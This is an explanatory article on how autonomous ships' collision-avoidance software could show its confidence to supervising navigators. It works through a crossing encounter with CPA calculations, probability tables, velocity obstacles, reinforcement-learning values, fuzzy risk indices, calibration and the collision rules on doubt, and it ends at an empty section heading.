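# How autonomous ships should communicate confidence in their collision-avoidance decisions

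## How a supervised ship avoids a collision

An autonomous ship can run some or all of its functions without action by anyone aboard. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). One function is keeping clear of other traffic. The software that does this is called the controller. It detects nearby ships, works out whether there is a risk of collision and plans a manoeuvre to avoid one.

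An operator, who is a qualified navigator, usually watches the controller and can take over. The operator works on the ship's bridge or in a remote operations centre, a control room ashore that may serve several ships. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* in July 2026 that the electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still carried two people while it awaited final approval. When the controller plans a turn, the operator has a few minutes to decide whether to allow or stop it. The quality of that decision depends heavily on what the controller displays about the turn, the reasons for it and its chance of working.

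### One crossing encounter

Suppose that own ship (mariners' term for the ship in their charge) is steering north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) in clear weather. Another motor ship, the target, is 4 nautical miles to the north-east (bearing 045), steering west at 10 knots. If neither ship changes course or speed, their tracks will cross.

The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, assign each ship a role. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, publishes the text. When two motor ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. A ship that comes up on another from well behind its beam is overtaking and must keep clear. When two motor ships cross, the one that has the other on its own starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Mariners call the ship with the duty to keep clear the give-way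 vessel. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first hold its course and speed. Own ship has the target on its starboard bow, so own ship gives way, and Rule 16 requires it to act early and substantially. (The rules also cover cases where a navigator doubts which situation applies.)

### From radar echo to track

The controller first needs to know that the target exists. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a navigation layer that merges data from cameras, laser scanners, microphones and standard ship instruments into one picture of the surroundings. Guidance and control functions then turn that picture into a route and rudder and engine commands.

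An operator with sea experience already knows the main instruments. Radar measures the range and bearing of an echo, and a tracking computer follows the echo from sweep to sweep to derive the other ship's course and speed. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers sets installed since July 2008, requires the tracker to show the trend of a target's motion within one minute and a prediction of that motion within three. Ships equipped with the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. This information is only as reliable as the other ship's equipment, and a small boat without a transmitter does not appear on AIS. The electronic chart adds depths, shoals and traffic lanes, which determine whether the ship has room to turn.

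Radar and AIS can give different data for the same ship. While the data roughly match, the display merges them into a single symbol. Once they differ enough, the IMO standard specifies that the display should show two separate targets and that no alarm should sound. An operator may therefore see two ships where there is one, without being alerted to the mismatch.

### CPA and TCPA

For each tracked ship the radar also displays two predictions. The distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) is how near the two ships will come, and the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long that will take. Both assume that neither ship changes course or speed. If **r** is own ship's position minus the target's, and **v** is own ship's velocity minus the target's, then, in the form that Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime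 Cyber-Physical Systems*, give:

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \text{CPA} = \lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA} \rVert$$

With own ship at the origin, the target lies 2.83 miles north and 2.83 miles east. Writing north first and east second, **r** is (−2.83, −2.83) and **v** is (12, 0) − (0, −10) = (12, 10). The product **r**·**v** is −62.2 and **v**·**v** is 244, so TCPA is 0.255 hours, or 15.3 minutes. At that time **r** is (0.23, −0.28), whose length gives a CPA of 0.36 miles, roughly 670 metres. Own ship will by then have crossed ahead of the target, which it should avoid under the crossing rule.

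The displayed CPA of 0.36 miles is less precise than its two decimals suggest. After three minutes of steady tracking, the IMO standard allows an error of 0.3 miles in the CPA at 95 per cent probability, so the ships could nearly collide or pass two-thirds of a mile apart. The older test of watching the compass bearing does not help much at this stage. Rule 7 requires a navigator to assume a risk of collision if the bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. In the first three minutes of this encounter, the bearing changes by little more than the one-degree error that the standard allows in the radar's bearing measurements.

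### Judging the risk and planning the turn

The controller now has to decide whether 0.36 miles in 15 minutes calls for action. For example, the simple controller that Sitorus and colleagues built as a test subject treats a ship as a threat if the TCPA is within a set look-ahead time, the CPA is smaller than a set radius and the distance is shrinking. If several ships qualify, it gives higher scores for a shorter TCPA, a smaller CPA and a faster approach, and responds only to the ship with the highest score. It always responds by setting half throttle and turning to starboard through a fixed angle.

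A better planner has to choose the angle of the turn, and the best choice isn't obvious. The table shows the results of the CPA formula for own ship's new course, assuming that the ship turns instantly and stays at 12 knots. Distances are in nautical miles, and "ahead" or "astern" means that own ship passes ahead or astern of the target.

| Turn to starboard | Made at once | Made after 5 minutes | Made after 10 minutes |
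|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 ahead | 0.36 ahead | 0.36 ahead |
| 10° | 0.04 astern | 0.09 ahead | 0.22 ahead |
| 20° | 0.44 astern | 0.18 astern | 0.08 ahead |
| 40° | 1.21 astern | 0.70 astern | 0.20 astern |
| 60° | 1.92 astern | 1.19 astern | 0.47 astern |

A turn of 10 degrees in the correct direction is much worse than no turn. It brings the ships within about 80 metres of each other, because own ship would have passed ahead and the small turn removes that clearance without taking it safely behind. Under Rule 8, alterations should be large enough for the other ship to notice, and a succession of small ones should be avoided. The geometry here gives a second reason to make a large turn. The table also shows that TCPA overstates the time available to act. The display shows 15 minutes, but a 40-degree turn loses more than 40 per cent of its passing distance if it starts five minutes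 late. If it starts ten minutes late, the ships pass closer than if own ship had not turned. A real ship needs time to swing, so the true margins are somewhat smaller.

Officers on large ships can already use the radar's trial manoeuvre function to simulate a change of course or speed. The simulation accounts for the ship's handling characteristics and counts down to the start of the manoeuvre. IMO requires this function only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above. In a trial manoeuvre, the officer chooses which change to test, whereas an officer supervising an autonomous controller has to check a change that the controller proposed.

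### Telling the operator

In the shore control system that Krogness describes, the crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship, which lets one crew watch several. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of them.

*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a 2021 concept paper by Porathe, describes in more detail what the alert should contain. It proposes a window that opens with the alarm and shows the present situation, the controller's interpretation of it and the action the controller plans to take, along with simple controls for overriding that action. A timer counts down to the moment when the controller will act on its own. The window is meant for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and the controller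 would handle anything faster alone. Because of the pandemic, Porathe held no interviews or focus groups with the people who would use the window. Porathe concedes that if the controller misinterprets the situation, the window will show irrelevant information, and if it detects no problem, no window will open.

### Who has the last word

The operator's options after the alert depend on the role that the ship's designers and owner have assigned. In the most familiar arrangement, the officer steers and the controller only advises. In a second, the controller prepares each manoeuvre and waits for approval. In a third, the controller announces the manoeuvre and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. A ship can also run without any human involvement in the decision.

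Approval and veto can look identical on a screen, with the same proposed track and the same two buttons, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy for five minutes, the 40-degree turn starts late under approval, and own ship passes at 0.70 miles instead of 1.21. Under a veto the turn starts on time, but a bad turn would too. Porathe prefers the veto because a slow operator or a broken link then causes no delay, and argues that a controller must always have a plan under way and never just hand the ship to someone who has lost track of events. The supporting example is a 2009 Air France crash over the Atlantic, in which ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors and the automation passed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crash is a good argument against abrupt handovers but a weaker one for the veto, since a controller that waits for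 approval can also have a default plan ready for when the time runs out.

IMO's four degrees of autonomy, the usual official classification, do not settle which role applies because they mostly describe where the people are. As Zhang and colleagues summarise them, they run from decision support, through remote control with and without seafarers aboard, to full autonomy. IMO's non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which it invited governments to apply from July 2026, comes closer to doing so. The code calls for a description of whether a human or software performs each function and who supervises it, while keeping a human master responsible in every mode.

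Once the turn is approved, or nobody has vetoed it, executing it is mechanically simple. In the simulated ship that Sitorus and colleagues use, the controller receives the autopilot's rudder and throttle commands, forwards them unchanged in open water, and replaces them when it has to avoid another vessel. An operator who disagrees can take over, and the MASS Code calls for the means of doing so to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. After the turn begins, Rule 8 requires a check on its effect until the other ship is finally past and clear. The radar's predictions are least reliable during this check, because own ship's turn disturbs the tracking.

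### The view from shore

Besides reading the instruments, an officer on the bridge can feel the deck heel in a turn and shudder when the bow slams into a sea. The officer can also see through the window which way the other ship is pointing, often before the radar registers a change of course. An operator ashore has only the camera and sensor data that the link carries. Porathe asks whether remote operators will still know how a hull behaves in a following sea, and how long an experienced deck officer can work ashore before losing the feel for a big ship's inertia.

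Delay is the other handicap, and its size depends on the cause. The MASS Code lists network latency among the factors that must be considered for a connection. In the crossing encounter the ships close at about 8 metres per second, so a two-second lag makes the picture 16 metres out of date, which hardly matters at 4 miles. The ships close by half a mile during a two-minute outage, or while an operator spends two minutes working out what is going on. The second delay is more likely where one person monitors several ships; an earlier research project, MUNIN, planned for up to six. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from a passive one, who stands by until the system signals that help is needed. The passive operator begins with almost no picture of the encounter.

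For a crossing much like this one, Porathe sketches a screen on which a solid green line turns to starboard and passes behind the other ship. The number 98 appears beside the line. Porathe calls it "some kind of certainty index" and does not define it. It could be the probability that the ships will pass at a safe distance, that the system has read the rules correctly, or that the other ship will hold its course. In the crossing considered here, the target is 4 miles off on the starboard bow, the CPA is 0.36 miles and the TCPA is 15 minutes, and the controller proposes to turn 40 degrees to starboard. The question is what the screen should show a passive operator who has spent the last twenty minutes on a different ship.

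## What "confidence" in a manoeuvre can mean

Suppose that the screen shows the proposed 40-degree turn with "87% confident" beside it. Confidence is the probability that the controller gives to a stated proposition. Like Porathe's 98, this figure comes without one, so nobody can check afterwards whether it was right. In the crossing encounter it could refer to any of these:

- The target exists, and the controller has its position, course and speed about right.
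- The encounter is a crossing in which own ship gives way.
- The target will keep its course and speed for the next quarter of an hour.
- After the turn, the ships will pass at least a stated distance apart.
- The 40-degree turn is better than the next best option.
- The encounter resembles those for which the designers built and tested the controller.

A controller can have good grounds for one of these kinds of confidence and poor grounds for another. For example, its radar may track another ship accurately, but the controller may still fail to predict that the ship's crew is about to turn.

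### The target, the rule and the other crew

Confidence that the target is there depends on the sensors and the weather. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a bearing resolution of 1 to 2.3 degrees for S-band radar, the type that works best in rain. At 4 miles, 2.3 degrees spans about 300 metres, so two boats sailing abreast can appear as one echo. X-band radar resolves 0.5 to 1 degree but is more affected by bad weather. Waves produce false echoes on both, haze and glare obscure the cameras' view, and a crew can switch off its AIS. Liu and colleagues list combining sensor data while accounting for its uncertainty as an open challenge, so a percentage for "the target is there" would depend on a method that engineers have not yet settled.

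Many controllers choose which collision-avoidance rule to apply from the other ship's bearing, using fixed sectors. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for unmanned surface vehicles (USVs), which are small crewless boats. It treats the 5 degrees on either side of the bow as head-on, and bearings from there to 112.5 degrees on the starboard side as a crossing in which own ship gives way. A hard boundary would make the planned turn jump as the bearing changed from 4.9 to 5.1 degrees, so the controller scores the encounter as a crossing on a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the published settings, a target 1 degree outside the head-on sector scores 0.74 as a crossing, and one 3 degrees outside it scores 0.96.

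These scores are steering weights, though they look like probabilities that the crossing rule applies. The controller multiplies them by a factor that shrinks as the CPA grows, so an unmistakable crossing with a large CPA gets a low score. The same simulations also show that safety and rule compliance can differ widely. With three to ten other boats in a small area, 93.6 per cent of runs reached the goal without a collision, but only 52.3 per cent of the head-on and crossing events passed the rule-compliance test.

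The other crew's intentions are even harder to account for, because the CPA formula assumes that the target will hold its course and speed. If the target turned 30 degrees to port just as own ship made its 40-degree turn, the passing distance would fall from 1.21 miles to 0.28. More radar sweeps cannot remove that uncertainty, although a radio call might. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) discusses the same problem for drones. Extrapolating the current velocity misses conflicts that a planned turn will create. One remedy is to run the calculation on intended velocities too, but this requires the other craft to share its intentions.

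### A probability for the passing distance

The passing distance is the easiest of these propositions to turn into a real probability. Suppose that the tracker puts the target's speed at 10 knots with a standard deviation of 2 knots, that the errors follow a normal distribution and that everything else is exact. The true speed then lies between 8 and 12 knots about two-thirds of the time. If own ship holds its course and the target makes *s* knots, the CPA formula reduces to:

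$$\text{CPA}(s) = \frac{2.83\,\lvert 12 - s\rvert}{\sqrt{144 + s^2}}$$

At 8 knots the CPA is 0.78 miles, at 10 knots it is 0.36, and at 12 knots the ships collide. Above 12 knots the target passes ahead of own ship and the CPA grows again. One standard deviation either way therefore covers outcomes from a collision to a pass at about 0.8 miles.

The ships pass within half a mile if the target's speed is between 9.31 and 15.46 knots, which is from 0.34 standard deviations below the estimate to 2.73 above it. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations:

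$$P(\text{CPA} < 0.5) = \Phi(2.73) - \Phi(-0.34) \approx 0.997 - 0.366 = 0.63$$

A confidence figure depends on which outcome it refers to. The same track gives a 35 per cent chance of passing within a quarter of a mile of the target, a 93 per cent chance of passing within a mile, and an 84 per cent chance that own ship will cross ahead.

A standard deviation of 2 knots in the speed estimate indicates a poor track, such as a controller might have soon after detecting a ship. An error of that size shifts the CPA by about 0.4 miles, whereas the IMO standard for a settled track implies a standard deviation in CPA of roughly 0.15 miles. If further tracking reduced the standard deviation in speed to half a knot without changing the estimate, the chance of passing within half a mile would rise from 63 to 91 per cent. The ship would be in no more danger than before, because the better data would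 only have confirmed an estimate that already put the CPA within half a mile. An operator who saw only the percentage rise could easily think the encounter was getting worse.

The next table repeats the calculation for turns made at once, again with the 2-knot standard deviation. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Turn to starboard | CPA if the target makes 10 knots | Chance of passing within half a mile | Chance of passing more than a mile apart |
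|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 63% | 7% |
| 10° | 0.04 | 87% | under 1% |
| 20° | 0.44 | 58% | under 1% |
| 40° | 1.21 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 60° | 1.92 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

For the 40-degree turn, the controller could truthfully display 99.8 per cent, the chance that the ships stay at least half a mile apart, or 86 per cent, the chance that they stay at least a mile apart. A similar figure, 87 per cent, is the chance that the 10-degree turn, the worst option in the table, will bring them within half a mile of each other.

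All these figures are conditional on the target existing and holding its course. To remove those conditions, the controller has to multiply probabilities. If it estimates a 98 per cent chance that the track is right, a 95 per cent chance that the target holds its course if the track is right, and a 99.8 per cent chance of a clear pass if both are true, then the probability that all three hold is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.998, or 93 per cent. The combined figure is correct but not very useful to an operator, because it doesn't show whether the doubt is about the track, which the operator would check on camera, or the target's intention, which the operator would check by radio.

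### A clear choice and a safe one

Confidence that one manoeuvre is better than another has no fixed relation to how safe either one is. In a crossing with open water all round, turns of 55 and 60 degrees give CPAs of 1.75 and 1.92 miles, and each has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of a pass at more than a mile. A planner that weighs passing distance against lost time might rate the two turns almost equally. If the screen showed its preference as a percentage, the figure would be close to 50, and an operator who mistook that for doubt about safety might intervene unnecessarily.

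The two ships could instead meet in a crowded strait, where shoal water limits own ship's turn to 20 degrees, a sandbank ahead rules out holding course, and a ship close astern rules out slowing down. That leaves a 10-degree turn, with a 13 per cent chance of keeping the ships at least half a mile apart, or a 20-degree turn, with a 42 per cent chance. The 20-degree turn is clearly better, so a display of the planner's preference would show high confidence, even though the ships would still have a 58 per cent chance of passing less than half a mile apart.

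Planners usually rank manoeuvres by a cost, typically a sum of weighted penalties for closeness, delay and rule-breaking. A cost is not a probability, but a standard formula called the softmax will turn any set of costs into percentages that add up to 100. For two manoeuvres with costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, the share of the first is:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_2 - c_1)}}$$

If two manoeuvres have costs of 4.1 and 6.0, the formula gives the lower-cost one 87 per cent confidence. It gives the same figure for costs of 104.1 and 106.0, although both manoeuvres might then be very bad, because it uses only the difference between the costs. If the designers had doubled every penalty, the original costs would be 8.2 and 12.0, and the display would show 98 per cent for the same choice in the same situation.

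### Collision cones and worst cases

Other controllers work with sets of velocities. The velocity obstacle of a target is the set of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision (coming within a chosen radius) if both ships kept their course and speed. Relative to the target, this set is a cone. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, enlarge the cone to allow for sensor error. They widen it by adding the largest possible position error to the target's size, then extend it in every direction by the largest possible velocity error. Their planner picks the permitted velocity closest to the ship's intended one, on the side the rules require. If no velocity qualifies, it slows the ship to a stop.

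The enlarged cone protects against every error within the bounds but doesn't show how probable each error is. With a half-mile radius and a target speed within 4 knots of the estimate, the cone rules out holding course, turning 10 degrees and turning 20 degrees, and permits the turns of 40 and 60 degrees. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but the cone doesn't distinguish between the three options it rules out, although their chances of a close pass in the table above range from 58 to 87 per cent.

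Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, measured the difference in five simulated encounters. For each encounter, they drew 10,000 combinations of position and velocity from within the error bounds and counted how many met the collision condition.

| Encounter | Draws leading to a collision | Draws inside the enlarged cone |
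|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 69.9% | 100% |
| Head-on | 62.7% | 100% |
| Overtaking | 51.9% | 100% |
| Parallel | 21.2% | 100% |
| Collinear (both on one line) | 1.9% | 99.9% |

The enlarged cone contains every velocity that could lead to a collision under some permitted error, so it gives the same warning for an encounter with a 2 per cent collision rate as for one with 70 per cent. A screen that turned red whenever own ship's velocity fell inside the cone would be red in all five encounters. The sampled percentages are closer to what an operator would want, but they are probabilities only if every error within the bounds is equally likely.

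Dietrich and colleagues also show that separate ranges for CPA and TCPA lose information. In the base encounter, a target speed of 8 knots gives a CPA of 0.78 miles after 16.3 minutes, and 12 knots gives a collision after 14.1 minutes. A display reading "CPA 0 to 0.8, TCPA 14 to 16" does not show that the collision would happen at the earlier time.

Rahman and colleagues replace the hard bounds with normally distributed errors and carry these through the CPA calculation. Their drones keep 50 to 200 metres apart, so their numbers do not transfer to ships, but two of their findings come from geometry that ships share. One is that the chance of an alarm is below 50 per cent when the other craft's predicted entry into the protected zone falls exactly at the system's look-ahead time. Errors push about half of the estimates past that limit, and some of the others predict no entry at all. In the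 base encounter, the target would enter a half-mile zone after 14.0 minutes. A controller with a 14-minute look-ahead could easily stay silent at first, and the operator should not read that silence as confidence that the way is clear. The system repeats the test as the craft close, so it has further chances to detect the conflict.

They also found that, in simulated drone traffic, a planner that makes the smallest change needed to leave the cone prevented fewer intrusions than a method that pushes for a larger CPA, especially when the craft approached each other slowly. The smallest change produces a pass exactly at the limit, so any error in the wrong direction puts the craft back inside the cone. In the base encounter, the smallest turn that clears half a mile is 21.5 degrees. With the target's speed uncertain by 2 knots, that turn has a 50 per cent chance of falling short, even though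 the planner would record it as meeting the limit.

### Learned values and attention

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning produce different numbers. They learn by trial and error in a simulator that rewards progress and penalises danger. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained one to steer a 340-metre ship past up to six others to a waypoint, choosing a rudder angle of up to 5 degrees every five seconds. One network, the actor, chooses the angle, and another, the critic, estimates the Q-value of that choice, meaning the total reward expected from it, with later rewards counting for less. The simulator penalises the controller whenever another ship enters an oval zone that extends 6.4 ship lengths ahead of the controlled ship and 1.6 astern.

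A Q-value combines how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be. In this simulator, a ship that has slightly entered the zone and is moving out again might be penalised 0.2 points per step, and one deep inside and still closing might be penalised 1.3. Ten steps of the milder penalty give a Q-value of −1.8 after discounting. A 15 per cent chance of ten steps of the heavier penalty, and otherwise no penalty, gives the same Q-value. The operator would want to treat a minor intrusion that is certain very differently from a small chance of a serious one.

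Yoshioka and Hashimoto wanted to make such a controller easier to understand, so they split the critic into parts:

$$Q = Q_{\text{waypoint}} + \sum_i Q_i$$

with one term *Qᵢ* for each other ship. A display can then colour each ship by the danger that the critic assigns to it. To find the purpose of a turn, they subtract the Q-values for going straight from those for the chosen rudder angle and look at which part improves. In one scenario the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance part rose. After 750 seconds it turned left, the waypoint part rose and the avoidance part fell, which indicates that the controller was accepting some extra danger to get back to its route.

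Yoshioka and Hashimoto also added an attention mechanism, which gives each of the other ships a weight for its influence on the steering. The weights add up to 1, so they measure only relative influence. If there is just one other ship, it gets a weight of 1 at any distance. In the simulation, an overtaking ship got nearly all the attention after the dangerous encounters were over. For this reason, they define the controller's intention toward a ship as its Q-value multiplied by its attention weight, rather than as attention alone. This product and the method of subtracting Q-values showed a similar trend at around 600 seconds but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. No navigator judged either method in the study, and they left further evaluation with experts to future work. The product may help an operator see which ship a turn is for, but it doesn't give the probability that the turn will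 work.

### Fuzzy degrees

Fuzzy logic has a longer history in ship collision avoidance. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) traces how researchers moved from traffic statistics to safety zones around a ship and then to collision risk indices, which they now commonly calculate from CPA and TCPA with fuzzy if-then rules. A typical rule is "if the CPA is small and the TCPA is short, then the risk is high". The system rates from 0 to 1 how well descriptions such as "small" and "short" fit.

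Suppose a designer counts a CPA as fully "small" at zero and not at all small at 1 mile, and a TCPA as fully "short" at 10 minutes and not at all short at 20. The base encounter, at 0.36 miles and 15.3 minutes, is then small to degree 0.64 and short to degree 0.47. Fuzzy systems often take the lower degree when a rule joins two conditions with "and", so under a rule that joins these two, "the risk is high" holds to degree 0.47. This degree measures how well a vague word fits the facts, and it would be the same even if the inputs were exact. It doesn't mean that 47 in 100 such encounters would end in a collision.

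Bakdi and Vanem's *Fullest COLREGs Evaluation Using Fuzzy Logic for Collaborative Decision-Making Analysis* (2022) describes one of the most complete systems of this kind, with 42 fuzzy rules representing COLREGs Rules 2 to 19 and 21 inputs that include water depth, visibility and sea state as well as traffic data. They checked it on a large database of real encounters. According to the transparency review by Zhang and colleagues, the system produces an "avoidance degree" with confidence levels attached. A display should show the degree and the confidence level as separate numbers. In "Own ship should keep clear, to degree 0.8", the 0.8 is the strength of the obligation, whereas a confidence level would have to be the likelihood that 0.8 is correct.

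### Doubt about the model and the tracker

Designers can use an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same job, to judge whether an encounter resembles those in training. If the networks give very different values to the same turn, the encounter is probably unlike those in training. Zhang, Chai and colleagues cite work on automated driving that uses ensembles this way. In their own tests, five controllers trained separately with the same standard method varied a lot, with an average success rate of 79.7 per cent and a standard deviation of 11.6 points. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all learned from the same simulator and can share its mistakes.

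An ensemble also takes the tracker's data as given. In the worked example, the 63 per cent depended on a standard deviation of 2 knots, which the tracker would have to supply. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates the target's motion and calculates a covariance, a measure of how large its errors are likely to be. A basic filter calculates the covariance from noise levels that its designers set beforehand. If the radar becomes much noisier than they assumed, the stated covariance stays the same. Suppose the true standard deviation of the target's speed were 4 knots but the tracker reported 2. The chance that the 40-degree turn would bring the ships within half a mile would be nearly 7 per cent, but the display would show 0.2 per cent.

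Zhang, Chai and colleagues designed a check for this fault. Before each measurement the filter predicts what the sensor will report. If the real measurements keep landing further from the predictions than the covariance allows, the covariance is too small. From these gaps the controller estimates what the errors really are, and it condenses the comparison into a trust factor for each target:

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert P_{\text{stated}} - P_{\text{estimated}} \rVert}$$

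The factor is 1 when the stated and estimated covariances agree, and falls toward 0 as they diverge, whether the filter is overcautious or overconfident. When several ships pose a risk, the controller uses the lowest of their factors. Like the other scores, the factor is not a probability, because its size depends on how the designers scale position and speed. But it measures whether the controller's stated uncertainty fits the data, which none of the other methods do.

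The controller uses the trust factor only in training, where it makes unreliable samples count for less. At sea, the comparison would act through the cone. The controller takes a covariance at least as large as both the stated and the estimated one, works out the largest position error at a chosen confidence level, and sets the half-angle of the cone to:

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{e_\perp}{d - e_\parallel} + \arcsin\frac{R}{d - e_\parallel}$$

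where *d* is the distance to the target, *R* the safety radius, and *e*∥ and *e*⊥ the errors along and across the line of sight. For a half-mile radius at 4 miles, the half-angle is 7.2 degrees with no error and 12.4 degrees with errors of 0.3 miles in both directions.

To test the training method, Zhang, Chai and colleagues simulated 2-metre boats in a square 32 metres across. During each run they corrupted the sensor data for three seconds, making the noise variance 100 times larger and the data two seconds old, while the filter still assumed normal conditions. With three to six other boats, the controller trained with the trust factor succeeded in 91.4 per cent of runs, against 79.7 per cent for the standard method. A third method, which learned its own noise estimate but had no trust factor, reached 86.1 per cent, and the difference from 91.4 was not statistically significant. In a further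 experiment with ten other boats, more than in training, the success rate was 82.0 per cent with the new cone and 68.5 per cent with an older type. No operator saw a trust factor in any of these tests. A warning such as "tracking errors larger than expected" could use the same comparison, but its value to a navigator is untested.

### Calibration

A stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predicted outcome happens. If a controller gives a 90 per cent probability of passing at more than half a mile in each of a hundred encounters, the ships should do so in about 90 of them. Of the methods above, the trust factor comes closest to a calibration check, but it covers only the tracker.

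A scoring rule condenses a record of forecasts into one number. The best known is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three controllers forecast the same ten encounters, and the ships stay more than half a mile apart in eight of them.

| Controller | Stated chance in the eight clear passes | Stated chance in the two close passes | Brier score |
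|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 0.01 |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0.20 |

Controller A always states 80 per cent and is right eight times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its operator cannot tell which encounters to worry about. Controller B distinguishes good manoeuvres from bad ones and scores far better. Controller C is overconfident, which worsens its score. If the true chance is 80 per cent, stating 80 per cent gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating anything else gives a worse one. Statisticians call this scoring rule proper because a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

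A designer could also use such a record to interpret the other numbers. For example, the designer could collect every encounter in which the critic's Q-value fell between −2.0 and −1.5 and display the share that ended in a pass inside half a mile. The operator would then see the probability of a pass that close instead of a raw Q-value.

### Why collisions cannot supply the record

Confidence in the most important proposition, "we will not collide", is nearly impossible to calibrate. If the chance of a collision is *p* per encounter, the chance of seeing none in *n* encounters is about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5 per cent when *pn* reaches 3. To support a claim of at most one collision per 100,000 encounters at the usual 95 per cent level, a controller would need 300,000 encounters without a collision. That would take 82 years for one ship that met ten others a day, or ten months for a hundred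 such ships, and after a major software update the old record might no longer apply. Scoring rules do not help either, because with events this rare, a controller that always puts the chance of collision at zero gets practically the same Brier score as one that states the true rate.

Designers can calibrate on more common events instead. After each encounter, they can check whether the ships passed within half a mile, whether the actual CPA fell inside the predicted range and whether the target held its course for the next ten minutes. They could check confidence in the rule against the judgement of experienced navigators. Even these events require a fairly long record. If a perfectly calibrated controller reports 87 per cent confidence in each of a hundred encounters, anything from about 80 to 94 successes would be unsurprising, so a hundred encounters are too few to distinguish 87 per cent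 from 83. Updating the forecast every second doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed, because 900 forecasts about one crossing still have only one outcome.

Manoeuvring also makes some forecasts impossible to check. Once own ship turns, nobody will find out whether it would have passed within half a mile on its old course. The forecast for the manoeuvre it made can still be scored, and simulators can run both courses. Recorded traffic like that used by Bakdi and Vanem is more realistic than simulation, but the navigators in it had already turned away from most of the dangerous encounters.

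The largest gap is between near passes and collisions. Checking calibration at half a mile mostly tests everyday errors, while collisions tend to come from unusual ones. In the worked example, the 0.2 per cent for the 40-degree turn is the chance that the target is making about 4 knots or less, almost three standard deviations below the estimate. Such an error can be far more common than a normal distribution predicts if the tracker has swapped the identities of two ships or merged two boats into one echo, and a few hundred ordinary encounters might never reveal this.

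## What the collision rules say about doubt

The COLREGs already prescribe what navigators must do in several kinds of doubt, so controller designers do not have to invent a policy. The wording below comes from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, a British notice that reprints the international text. The international rules in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, amended to June 2023, have substantially the same wording on collision risk, avoiding action and the types of encounter.

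### Doubt about the encounter

Rule 7 requires every ship to use all available means to find out whether there is a risk of collision. If any doubt remains, the crew must treat the risk as real. They must not make assumptions from "scanty information, especially scanty radar information", so they can never treat missing data as evidence of safety. Even a changing compass bearing does not rule out a risk, particularly at close range or near a tow or a very large ship.

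Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft (behind) the other ship's beam, which is more than 112.5 degrees from that ship's bow. A crew in any doubt about whether they are overtaking must assume that they are, and keep clear. This duty lasts until they are finally past and clear, even if the bearing changes, so a screen that switched from "overtaking" to "crossing" as their ship drew forward would be wrong.

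Rule 14 treats head-on meetings in the same way. A crew in doubt must assume that the meeting is head-on and turn to starboard. This makes little difference if the other ship is slightly to starboard, because own ship would also have to keep clear in a crossing. If the other ship is slightly to port, own ship must turn, although it would have to hold its course in a crossing. Rule 12 has a similar clause for sailing vessels, which also requires the crew in doubt to act.

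The "give-way" and "stand-on" roles apply only between ships in sight of one another, meaning that one can be observed visually from the other, so they no longer apply once fog hides the ships. A display that still labelled own ship "stand-on" at that point would be wrong, however good the radar track was. Under Rule 19, a crew who detect another ship by radar alone must instead take avoiding action in ample time if a close-quarters situation or a risk of collision is developing. As far as possible, they must not turn to port for a ship forward of the beam, unless they are overtaking it, or turn towards a ship abeam or further aft. If they hear a fog signal that seems to come from forward of the beam, they must slow to the minimum speed at which their ship still steers, unless they have established that there is no risk of collision.

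### Doubt about the other crew

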